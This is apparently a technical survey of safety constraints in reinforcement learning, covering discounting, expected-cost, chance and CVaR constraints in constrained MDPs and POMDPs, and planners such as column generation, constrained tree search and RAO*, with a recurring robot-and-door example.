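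Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue for the long-run average in tasks that never end in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. When an agent can't represent every possible policy, one policy often has a higher discounted value than another in some states and a lower value in others, so "the best policy" isn't defined until someone decides how to weight the states. Weighting them by where the agent starts overemphasizes its early steps. Weighting them by how often the policy visits each state gives the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so γ no longer affects which policy is best. For example, if the robot that bumps into somebody every hundred steps is switched on at a random point in its cycle, its expected discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is exactly 1, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives its long-run average of 0.01.

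A high enough γ would also lead to the policy with the best average reward, but Naik and colleagues object that the threshold depends on dynamics the agent doesn't know and that most learning algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. They allow that discounting may still be useful inside an algorithm. Their first objection is weaker against a safety limit, because the limit normally specifies the starting belief and so gives each policy a single number. I think their objection about early life is decisive for accidents that can happen at any time. A poorly chosen γ can let a dangerous policy pass a safety limit, whereas applied to rewards it leads to a worse policy.

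But average cost is a poor measure of accidents that happen only once. An accident with a single cost of 1 adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps, so the robot with the certain accident has an average cost of zero. If every step after the accident has a cost of 1 instead, the average is 1 for any robot with a constant risk, whether that risk is 0.001 or 0.1 per step. The average suits harms that recur, such as bumps or energy use. *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy, which rules out accidents with no recovery.

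The theory of constrained average-reward problems is also younger. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) called the problem "poorly understood". *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) noted that, under a weaker assumption, earlier results had not settled whether an efficient algorithm could keep both the lost reward and the accumulated violations to roughly the square root of the number of steps. This assumption allows some policies to cut the agent off from part of the world, but it still excludes avoidable accidents from which the agent cannot recover.

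### Two discount factors

A designer can also discount reward and cost at different rates. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses one factor for both, while *ProSh* (2025) uses separate factors and notes that practitioners often set the cost factor higher. With a factor of 0.99 for reward and 0.999 for cost, the accident-prone robot has a discounted cost of 0.50, which exceeds the limit of 0.1.

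Discounting cost but not reward is dangerous. Suppose the robot at the solid door discounts cost by a factor of 0.99 per step. It can stand still for 69 steps and then open the door without checking. The person hasn't moved, so the chance of hitting them is still 0.1, but the discounted cost has halved to 0.05 and the reward is still 10.

Using separate discount factors for reward and cost makes planning harder. With a single factor, a planner can multiply cost by a fixed weight, subtract it from the reward and solve an ordinary unconstrained problem. With factors of 0.99 for reward and 0.999 for cost, the weight of cost relative to reward grows at every step, and by step 500 it is about 92 times what it was at the start, so the best action depends on the time as well as on the belief.

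### Discounting the worst moment

Reachability analysis, a method from control engineering, uses the largest safety margin the agent will ever meet instead of a sum of costs. The margin ℓ(x) is negative when state x is safe and positive when it violates the constraint. The value V(x) is the largest margin the agent will meet starting from x, so V(x) = max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}, where x′ is the next state under the agent's policy. If V(x) is not positive, the agent never violates the constraint from x onward. The equation for V isn't a contraction. If the margin is −1 everywhere, the true value is −1, but V = 5 in every state also satisfies the equation.

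Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version, the discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

The discounted equation is a contraction, so it has one solution, which approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. When γ is below 1, the solution can class an unsafe state as safe. Suppose a robot will unavoidably collide with something in n steps, and its margin is −1 until the collision and +1 when it happens. The equation gives V = 2γⁿ − 1. At γ = 0.99, this is negative when the collision is 69 or more steps away, so the equation classes the robot as safe even though it is certain to crash.

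In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) avoid this by requiring the agent to reach a goal as well. If γ is read as the chance that the process continues, stopping before a crash counts as success when the agent only has to stay safe, but stopping before the goal counts as failure when it must also reach one. Hsu and colleagues prove that for any γ, the discounted solution never counts a state as successful when it isn't. The proof doesn't cover errors in a learned approximation, and their neural network for a simulated lunar lander had a false-success rate of 20%.

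In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) keep the sign correct by discounting the margin itself. Multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign, so a violation still registers however far away it is. But its value shrinks with distance. At γ = 0.99, a violation of size 1 that is 500 steps ahead has a value of about 0.007, and a small learning error could hide it.

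The method in *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks ahead a random number of steps, takes the worst margin seen on the way and only then uses the learned value. In simulations of a humanoid robot that could fall or be hit by a ball, it gave 98% to nearly 100% of the possible warning time, against about 22% for the discounted equation. Discounting was probably not the main cause of the difference, since the new method did almost as badly (22% to 26%) when it looked only one step ahead. On the physical robot, the new method scored 74% on the ball task and the discounted equation scored 14%.

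These methods assume that the agent sees the state. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, define safety over the visible state together with a belief about a hidden task. Their discounted value is exactly the probability of no violation before a random stop, and it obeys a Bellman equation that is a contraction. They get this result by multiplying a safety indicator over the steps, which works because their agent always observes whether it is currently violating the constraint. A robot that can't feel a bump doesn't have that information. Suppose a person is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and the robot pushes through both without noticing anything. Multiplying its beliefs that each door was clear gives a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 probability that nobody was hurt, but the true probability is 0.

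## What can a safety constraint promise when the state is uncertain?

A safety constraint's guarantee depends on which quantity the designer chooses to limit, such as the expected number of collisions per run or the probability of at least one. If a person is behind one of two doors and a robot pushes through both, it is certain to hit that person, so both quantities equal 1. They usually differ. Suppose another robot's sensor comes loose in one run out of ten, and the robot hits ten people in such a run and nobody in the others. Its expected number of collisions per run is also 1, but its probability of at least one collision is only 0.1.

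### Limiting the expected cost

The most common choice is the expected total. A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost function C and a limit d, and the agent has to solve

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard treatment. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute this form's popularity to its symmetry with the reward, which lets methods built for rewards work for costs too.

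Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the version for hidden states, the constrained POMDP. It replaces the cost of an action in a state by its average under the belief:

C(b, a) = Σ b(s) C(s, a)

At the solid door, C(b, open) is the probability that a person is there, which is 0.027 after one "clear" reading and 0.0069 after two. The limit d applies to the expected cost at the starting belief, before any reading. The robot that opens the door only after two "clear" readings has an expected cost of 0.004 rather than 0.0069, because it gets both readings in only 58% of its runs.

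### Limiting the probability of failure

A chance constraint limits the probability that the agent ever enters a set U of unsafe states within T steps:

Pr( sₜ ∈ U for some t ≤ T ) ≤ δ

For a single decision, the belief version adds up the probabilities of the states in which the action would fail. With δ = 0.01, opening the door violates the constraint after one "clear" reading and satisfies it after two.

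With several decisions, the agent has to keep only the part of the belief in which no failure has happened yet. At the two doors, pushing through the first removes one half of the belief and pushing through the second removes the other, so the probability of safety is correctly zero. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, point out that the remaining part predicts different future observations from the full belief, so a planner needs one distribution for the reward and another for the constraint.

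Designers often avoid this work by using a bound. The probability of at least one failure is never larger than the expected number of failures, so limiting the expected number to δ also enforces the chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation. For the robot with the loose sensor, the bound is ten times too strict because all the failures occur in the same runs.

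A chance constraint can also require that the total cost exceed a level ℓ with probability at most ε. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, this is the same as requiring the value at risk, the smallest level that the total cost exceeds with probability at most ε, to be at most ℓ.

### Limiting the worst cases

Neither the chance of failure nor the value at risk takes into account how bad a failure is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a random cost X, the definition is

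CVaR_α(X) = min over w of [ w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α ]

Some papers, such as *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026), label CVaR by the confidence level 1 − α instead, so a "95% CVaR" is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes.

| Policy | Expected cost | Chance of any harm | Value at risk, 1% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 in 5% of runs | 0.05 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
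| Cost of 100 in 0.05% of runs | 0.05 | 0.05% | 0 | 5 |

Both policies have the same expected cost. The second looks harmless under value at risk, and only CVaR ranks it as worse than the first. At the door, however, every collision has a cost of 1, so the CVaR of opening is the smaller of b/α and 1. Limiting it to 0.2 over the worst 5% is then the same as limiting the chance of a collision to 1%, so CVaR adds nothing unless harms differ in size.

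When the state is hidden, planners can also differ in where they apply CVaR. Earlier planners applied it to the total cost of a run or to the value of the next belief, and still averaged the immediate cost over the hidden states. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies it to the immediate cost under the current belief, so an ordinary planner needs only a new cost function. The paper's error bound contains the factor 1/α once. When CVaR is applied to the next belief's value, the factor can multiply at every step, reaching about ten trillion after ten steps with α = 5%.

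Under their cost function with α = 5%, opening the door has a CVaR cost of 1 at every belief above 0.05, so a 6% chance that a person is there counts the same as a 60% chance. Looking once before opening lowers the average CVaR cost of opening from 1 to 0.66, even if the robot opens the door regardless of the reading and hits just as many people.

### Limits at every step

A designer can also limit the expected cost separately at each step t:

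E[ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξₜ for every t

This is still an average over runs. A robot that looks once and then opens whatever the reading has an expected cost of 0.1 at its second step, which meets a limit of 0.1. But after an "occupied" reading, it opens at a risk of 0.31. The stricter version, C(bₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξₜ at every belief the agent reaches, forbids this. Zhitnikov and Indelman propose a version in between, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − ε over future observations, every belief along the way assigns the safe states a probability of at least δ. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) likewise concludes that a cumulative limit averaged over observations is not enough to assure safety.

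*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how much reward a planner loses when a constraint must hold in every situation rather than on average. The planner faces one of two equally likely situations and may violate a limit in 5% of decisions. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and never violates the limit in the first situation, but violates it 10% of the time in the second. Deferring earns 0.3 and never violates the limit. If the 5% is an average, the planner can use the cautious plan in both situations and earn 0.80. If the 5% must hold in each situation, the planner has to defer in the second, and the average reward drops to 0.55. In the paper's wargame simulations, one method that constrained only the average met its violation budget overall but violated the limit at almost four times the allowed rate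 in one scenario.

### Avoidance with probability one

The strictest form requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every run that can occur:

Pr( Σ C(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d ) = 1

With d = 0, an action is allowed only if it is safe in every state of the belief support, the set of states that the history has not ruled out. The robot is never allowed to open the solid door, because even ten "clear" readings in a row leave a chance of about one in nine million that someone is there. The robot always goes round and earns 4.

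| Condition for opening | Quantity at belief b | No reading | One "clear" | Two "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.01 | b | 0.10, fails | 0.027, fails | 0.0069, passes |
| Chance of collision at most 1% | b | 0.10, fails | 0.027, fails | 0.0069, passes |
| CVaR over the worst 5% at most 0.2 | smaller of 20b and 1 | 1, fails | 0.54, fails | 0.14, passes |
| No collision, with probability one | whether b is above 0 | fails | fails | fails |

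The last row depends only on which probabilities in the model are zero. If the modeller assumes that the sensor never misses a person, one "clear" reading is enough to open the door, but if the modeller assumes that it misses one person in a million, no number of readings is enough. Rounding a small probability down to zero can therefore make a promise with probability one false.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) allows a positive damage budget and has the agent track how much remains. It proves that the agent needs no memory beyond the remaining budget and the current state. But the agent in the paper observes the damage. A robot that can't feel a bump has to assume the worst each time, so with a budget of one collision, it could open only one door that might lead to a collision.

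An anytime constraint requires the total cost so far to stay within the limit at every moment. If costs are never negative, this is the same as limiting the final total. The two constraints differ for something like fuel use, where a refill counts as a negative cost but doesn't help a car that has already run out.

Strict limits also make a useless agent hard to recognise. Bagci and colleagues observe that a learner that always defers has a perfect safety record, and one can't tell from the record whether it failed to find a safe plan or no safe plan existed. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan violates a limit at most 5% of the time takes at least 59 trials without a violation. At the door's 1% limit it would take 299, and the robot that always goes round never runs any of these trials.

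### A penalty is not a constraint

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a fixed multiple λ of the cost from the reward. With one decision left at the solid door, the robot then opens if 10 − λb is more than 4, so λ = 600 makes it open exactly when the risk b is below 1%. If an urgent parcel raises the reward for getting through from 10 to 30, the robot accepts a risk of up to 4.3% under the same penalty and opens after a single "clear" reading. A constraint would have kept the limit at 1% whatever the reward.

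Experiments also show that the right penalty depends on the reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that tasks in which the agent earned more reward needed a larger penalty to meet the limit. Since the agent's reward grows during training, a penalty that is right at the end may be so large at the start that the agent learns only to avoid cost. In a simulated task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the agent never learned to earn any reward. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), when the penalty was added directly to the reward, even the smallest non-zero weight tested, 0.01, cut visits to lava almost to the minimum.

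Careful tuning does not always solve these problems, because sometimes no penalty weight gives the right policy. Suppose an agent has two policies and the limit on expected cost is 1. Policy A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, and policy B has a reward and a cost of 0. An even mixture of the two has an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 5, the highest possible within the limit. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, A scores 10 − 2λ and B scores 0. The agent chooses A and exceeds the limit if λ is below 5, and chooses B and gets no reward if λ is above 5. When λ is exactly 5, both policies and all their mixtures score the same, so maximising the score does not single out the even mixture.

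*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step meets both requirements. No fixed weights on the three regions reliably lead to this policy, because the only weights that make it optimal make every other policy optimal too.

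### The linear program

A constrained MDP has an exact solution that avoids guessing λ. The trick is to choose how often the agent takes each action in each state, and to work out the policy afterwards. These frequencies are the occupancy measure of a policy:

q(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr( sₜ = s, aₜ = a )

Some authors multiply it by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in q, so the whole problem is a linear program:

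maximise Σ q(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σ q(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ d

Σₐ q(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) q(s, a) for every s′

q(s, a) ≥ 0

Here μ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The third line is a conservation rule under which the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. After a solver finds the best q, the policy takes action a in state s with probability q(s, a) / Σ q(s, a′), as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes.

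In the glass door example, suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.05. The optimal policy always opens the door when the space behind it is clear. The space is occupied in 10% of runs, and the limit allows the robot to open the door in half of these. The solution is therefore q(occupied, open) = 0.05 and q(occupied, go round) = 0.05, with an expected reward of 9.7. When a person is visible behind the glass, the robot opens the door onto them with probability 0.5.

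For a POMDP the states in this program would be the infinitely many beliefs, so planners have to approximate it.

### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Every linear program has a dual program, with one variable for each constraint. The variable for the cost limit is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which measures how much more reward the agent could earn per unit of loosening the limit, for a small change. In the glass door example, λ is 6, because each extra collision allowed replaces a detour worth 4 with a passage worth 10. If each collision is penalised by 6, opening the door onto a person scores 10 − 6 = 4, the same as going round, so the robot can randomise between the two.

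The Lagrangian method finds the price by trial. It scores a policy π by its expected reward V_R(π) and its expected cost V_C(π):

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ ( V_C(π) − d )

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary problem with reward R − λC, which works for beliefs as well as for states. After each round, the method raises the price if the cost was over the limit and lowers it if the cost was under, with a step size η:

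λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( V_C(π) − d ) )

In the example with policies A and B, let λ start at 0.5 and η be 1. The agent chooses A, which exceeds the limit by 1, so λ rises to 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 5.5. The agent then chooses B, and λ drops back to 4.5. From then on the agent alternates between the two policies. Its average reward of 5 and average cost of 1 match the constrained optimum, but stopping at any point leaves either A, which breaks the limit, or B, which earns nothing.

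Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. If some policy meets the limits with room to spare, the sequence of actions meets them in the long run and earns almost the best possible reward, even if no single policy used along the way does. As a remedy, they train the agent for many values of λ and keep updating λ while the agent is in use. This requires measuring the cost during use, which the robot at the solid door can't do if it doesn't sense its collisions.

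During training, the Lagrange multiplier can respond too late to constraint violations. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes how violations continue while the multiplier is still small, and how it then grows too large and makes the agent overcautious. Their method adds an immediate correction whenever the policy is over the limit, without changing the solutions of the original problem. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that many earlier guarantees covered only an average or mixture of the policies tried during training, and proves convergence for the final policy.

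### Is it acceptable to randomise?

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues) defines a mixed policy as a random choice among policies, which the agent makes before its first action and keeps for the whole run. An even mixture of A and B therefore has a cost of 2 in half of its runs and 0 in the rest. Its average cost is 1, which meets the limit, but it would badly violate a constraint that the cost may exceed 1 in at most 1% of runs.

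This is acceptable only if a low cost in one run makes up for a high cost in another. That is true of energy or tyre wear, where refusing to randomise would cut the reward from 5 to 0 for no benefit. It isn't true of injuries, because the person behind the glass gains nothing from the runs in which the robot went round.

In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) objects to randomised policies because they are unpredictable, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. That objection is easier to meet, because an agent that strictly alternates between A and B from run to run is predictable and has the same average cost. Its cost still exceeds 1 in every second run, so limiting an average is the more serious fault.

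Randomising loses its advantage under stricter constraints. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) explains why this happens when a limit must hold at every step. Mixing a safe action with an unsafe one brings the average within the limit at the current step, but the runs where the agent took the unsafe action violate the limit at the next step. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that under an anytime constraint, some deterministic policy achieves at least as much reward as any randomised one.

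The linear program efficiently finds the best randomised policy for an expected-cost limit, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. When the state is visible and there is only one limit, McMahan gives an efficient method for finding a deterministic policy as close to the optimum as desired. The limit can be on expected cost, on the total cost with probability one, or on the cost at every moment. For chance constraints, even finding a deterministic policy that meets the limit is NP-hard.

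## How is a policy within a cost limit computed when the model is known?

Hiding the state makes planning hard even without a cost limit. A computer can solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partly observable. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for all POMDPs would also solve every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Adding a cost limit can't make planning easier in general, because an unconstrained POMDP is a constrained one whose limit is too high to matter.

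### What the hardness results cover

The PSPACE result applies to models that list every state, action and observation, and it allows any representation of the policy. If the policy must have a short description, the problem falls into a lower complexity class that still contains NP, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for several kinds of POMDP no polynomial-time planner can guarantee a value within a constant factor of the best, unless complexity classes that most researchers think are different turn out to be equal. For some kinds, this holds unconditionally.

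As *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes, Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given value. This holds for discounted, total and average rewards. It also applies to safety limits, because asking whether some policy keeps the expected discounted cost at or below d is the same question with the sign reversed.

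A planner can still approximate discounted values, because late steps have little weight. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. Everything after the first 459 steps then adds at most 1 to a return that could reach 100, so a planner can find the optimal value to within 1 by solving the finite problem over those 459 steps. Longer horizons narrow the range further, until the planner can tell whether the optimal value is above or below the threshold. If the two are exactly equal, the planner may never be able to tell, but a designer can avoid this problem by accepting a small tolerance on the limit. The undiscounted chance of *ever* failing has no such cut-off, because the failure may come at any time.

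### When the observations are informative

In the simplest hard problems that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis constructed, the observations contain no information about the state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, asked how much easier planning becomes if every observation has to be at least somewhat informative. They require a constant κ above 0 such that, for any two beliefs b and b′,

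difference between the predicted observations ≥ κ × difference between b and b′

where each difference is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the sensor at the solid door, κ is 0.6. If two beliefs differ by 0.1 in the probability of a person, their predictions for the next reading differ by 0.06. If the sensor were right only 60% of the time, κ would be 0.2.

For S states, A actions, O observations and a horizon of H steps, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in time

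H (OA)^( C log(SH/ε) / κ⁴ )

where C is a constant. The exponent grows with the size of the problem, but only logarithmically, which makes the time quasipolynomial.

The algorithm works because old observations matter less over time. Suppose one agent starts with the correct belief and another considers all states equally likely, and both then receive the same observations. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected difference between their beliefs after t steps is at most S(1 − κ⁴)ᵗ. With two states, this bound falls below 0.01 after 39 steps if κ = 0.6 and after about 3,300 if κ = 0.2. The planner can therefore use a finite window of recent actions and observations, whose length depends heavily on sensor quality.

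The assumption can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states. The door sensor just meets this requirement, with two readings for two states. If the modeller adds a thick panel that may or may not be there, there are four states but still only two readings, so κ drops to zero.

Golowich and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these problems, even for a fixed κ, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Golowich and colleagues' proof therefore no longer rules out a polynomial-time planner. The refutation doesn't provide one, because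 their proof translates logic problems into POMDPs, and deriving a faster planner would require translating POMDPs into logic problems. The PSPACE result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis.

### Planning at sampled beliefs

Practical planners use approximations and rely on the problem not being one of the worst cases. Point-based value iteration applies the Bellman equation only at a finite sample of beliefs that the agent could reach. For each belief, it keeps the best plan found so far, stored as a list of the plan's values in each hidden state. *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, adds a second list for the plan's costs.

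The best plan at a belief now also depends on how much cost the agent may still incur. An earlier exact method ignored this and discarded every plan that exceeded the full limit at any stage, which can rule out a good policy, because a costly plan may be affordable if the agent rarely needs it. Kim and colleagues instead sample pairs of a belief b and a remaining budget d. For each pair and each action a, the planner:

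- subtracts the action's expected cost C(b, a) from d and divides the rest by γ;
- gives the agent this new budget after every possible observation;
- solves a small linear program for each observation, to find the mixture of stored plans with the highest reward within the budget.

One more linear program then mixes the actions. With a single limit, no mixture needs more than two plans.

Giving the agent the same budget after every observation saves computation but can lose reward. Suppose the robot at the solid door can look once, its limit is 0.02 and there is no discounting. The best policy is to look and open the door if the reading is "clear", which has an expected cost of exactly 0.02 and earns 8.44. Under equal budgets, the robot may incur an expected cost of 0.02 after either reading. It therefore opens the door 74% of the time after "clear" and 6.5% of the time after "occupied",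 and earns only 7.39. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the budget freely would be better, but say the number of combinations would grow very quickly. They found equal budgets good enough in practice.

They also show that an agent may still need to randomise when the state is hidden. In their example, the agent can act once, at a cost of 1, and earns 1 if it is still in the right state, which it leaves with probability 0.1 per step. The cost limit is 0.95 and γ is 0.9. A deterministic agent can't act immediately without exceeding the limit. If it waits one step, the discounted cost falls to 0.9, but the expected discounted reward is only 0.81. An agent that acts immediately with probability 0.95, and otherwise never acts, meets the limit and has an expected reward of 0.95.

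In a problem where the goal is to raise an alarm soon after a hidden change, exact methods could plan at most six steps ahead. The point-based method planned more than ten steps ahead, and its results were close to the exact ones where both were available. It also handled a ticket-booking dialogue with 1,945 states, in which the agent asked more questions when the limit on wrong tickets was lower.

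The planner can produce policies that exceed the cost limit because it estimates costs only from the sampled beliefs. Kim and colleagues suggest using upper bounds on cost if this is a serious problem, but they did not do so in their experiments. I would not use the method for a safety limit without those bounds.

### Mixing whole policies

Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, keep the limit out of the POMDP solver altogether. They use a linear program with one variable xπ for each policy π, the probability that the agent chooses π before the run starts:

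maximise Σ xπ V_R(π)

subject to Σ xπ V_C(π) ≤ d, Σ xπ = 1 and xπ ≥ 0

There are too many policies to list, so the planner adds them one at a time, a technique called column generation. It starts with the lowest-cost policy. In each round, it solves the linear program over the policies it has so far, which also yields a Lagrange multiplier λ. It then solves an ordinary POMDP with reward R − λC and adds the resulting policy. The planner stops when λ no longer changes.

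At the solid door, with one look available, a limit of 0.05 and no discounting, this takes three rounds.

| Round | Best mixture so far | Expected reward | λ | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always go round | 4 | 0 | Open without looking |
| 2 | Go round (1/2), open without looking (1/2) | 7 | 60 | Look, then open on "clear" |
| 3 | Look first (5/8), open without looking (3/8) | 9.03 | 19.5 | None that improves the mixture |

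In the second round, looking first scores 8.44 − 60 × 0.02 = 7.24, while the two older policies score 4. In the third, looking first and opening without looking both score 8.05, and no other policy scores higher. In each round, λd plus the highest score is an upper bound on the reward any policy could earn within the limit. In the last round the bound is 19.5 × 0.05 + 8.05 = 9.03, which equals the reward of the mixture, so the mixture is optimal.

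Walraven and Spaan prove that with an exact POMDP solver and a finite horizon, the method always ends at an optimal solution, which for one agent mixes at most two policies. The method needs no discounting, which they consider an advantage because a discounted amount of fuel or money has no clear meaning.

Exact solvers are too slow for all but small problems, so the practical version runs a point-based solver for a limited time and converts the result into a policy graph. Each node of the graph gives an action, and each observation determines the next node. The graph may not be the best policy, but the planner can compute its expected cost exactly from the model, without listing every belief the agent might reach. Errors in the solver can therefore lower the reward, but they can't push the expected cost above the limit. Walraven and Spaan left the method of Kim and colleagues out of their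 comparison partly because it lacks this guarantee.

An earlier planner solves a linear program over a finite set of beliefs. In a maze where the robot could make two moves on average, it earned a reward of 64.58, while the newer planner earned 118.66, within 0.04 of the upper bound on the optimum. In a larger hallway problem with four moves, the earlier planner earned 89 and the newer one earned 240, but the upper bound was about 102 higher than that, so the optimum remained uncertain.

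The method also works for several agents that share a budget. For six bridges with a common repair budget over 24 steps, the reward was within 0.2% of the bound. The guarantee applies only to the average cost. With the smallest budget, the average equalled the limit of 572, but the standard deviation of the cost across runs was 82, so many single runs must have exceeded the limit.

### Searching from the current history

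Both planners compute a policy before the agent starts. According to *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning* (2024), such offline methods can't handle large or continuous problems, but an online planner can, because it considers only what may follow from the current history. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, presents an online planner that needs only a simulator, not explicit tables of probabilities.

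The planner builds a tree whose branches are actions and observations. Each simulation starts from a hidden state drawn from the current belief and moves down the tree. At every node it takes the action with the highest value of

Q_R − λQ_C + a bonus for actions it has seldom tried

where Q_R and Q_C are the average reward and cost that followed this action in earlier simulations. When the simulation leaves the tree, the planner adds a node and finishes the run with a simple default policy. It updates the averages along the path, then adjusts λ as in the Lagrangian method, using the estimated cost of the best first action. When time runs out, the agent takes the best first action, or randomises between actions with nearly equal scores to bring the expected cost to the limit. It then works out how much cost its plan allows from the next step on and searches again.

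As a baseline, Lee and colleagues tried forbidding every action whose estimated cost was over the limit. The first simulations mostly followed the default policy and incurred high costs, so nearly every action looked too costly and the agent ended up acting at random. On four versions of the rock-collecting task RockSample with a limit of 1, the agent's average cost was between 12.7 and 16.3.

| Number of states | Cost, tree search with λ | Cost, offline linear program |
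|---|---|---|
| 3,201 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 12,544 | 0.56 | 1.20 |
| 247,808 | 0.09 | No result |
| 7,372,800 | 0.69 | No result |

The offline planner had ten minutes per problem, and the tree search needed only a few seconds per decision. But the tree search has a weaker guarantee: Lee and colleagues prove that λ approaches its best value as the number of simulations grows without bound, which doesn't bound how far the cost can exceed the limit when the agent has to act after a few seconds. They also tested the tree search on the video game Pong, with the state visible and a cost for leaving the centre of the screen. The average cost was 49.95 with a limit of 50, and 25.36 with a limit of 20, which is more than a quarter above the limit.

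The original planner requires discrete states and actions. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs* (2022) extends the approach to continuous ones.

### Planning within a failure probability

A limit on the probability of failure needs a different calculation, because a second failure in the same run must not count again. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO∗*, base their planner on the execution risk, the probability of at least one failure from the current belief onwards:

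risk = p + (1 − p) p′

Here p is the probability that the next action fails, and p′ is the probability of a later failure given that it doesn't. If a person is behind one of two doors, p is 0.5 for the first push and p′ is 1, so the total risk is correctly 1.

RAO∗ searches forward from the starting belief and explores the plans with the most promising rewards first. For the parts of a plan it has not yet explored, it uses an estimate of risk that is never higher than the true risk. If this estimate already puts a plan over the limit, RAO∗ can discard the plan without exploring it further. With a limit of 1% at the solid door, it can discard the plan to open the door immediately, which has a risk of 10%, and the plan to open it after one "clear" reading, which has a risk of 2% over the whole run. It keeps the plan to open the door only after two "clear" readings, which has a risk of 0.4%.

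Santana and colleagues applied RAO∗ to restoring a power supply and to planning for autonomous science agents. They describe its policies as optimal among deterministic ones, though later researchers have argued that these policies can fall far short of the optimum. The search also has to enumerate beliefs, which limits it to discrete problems of moderate size.

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) replaces much of this search with a neural network. The network takes a summary of the belief, such as its mean and spread, and outputs the expected return, the probability of failure and a probability for each possible next action. To train it, the planner simulates many runs using tree search. The simulator knows the true state, so it can label each step by whether a failure happened at that step or later in the run. The network learns to predict these labels, and the improved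 network guides the next round of runs.

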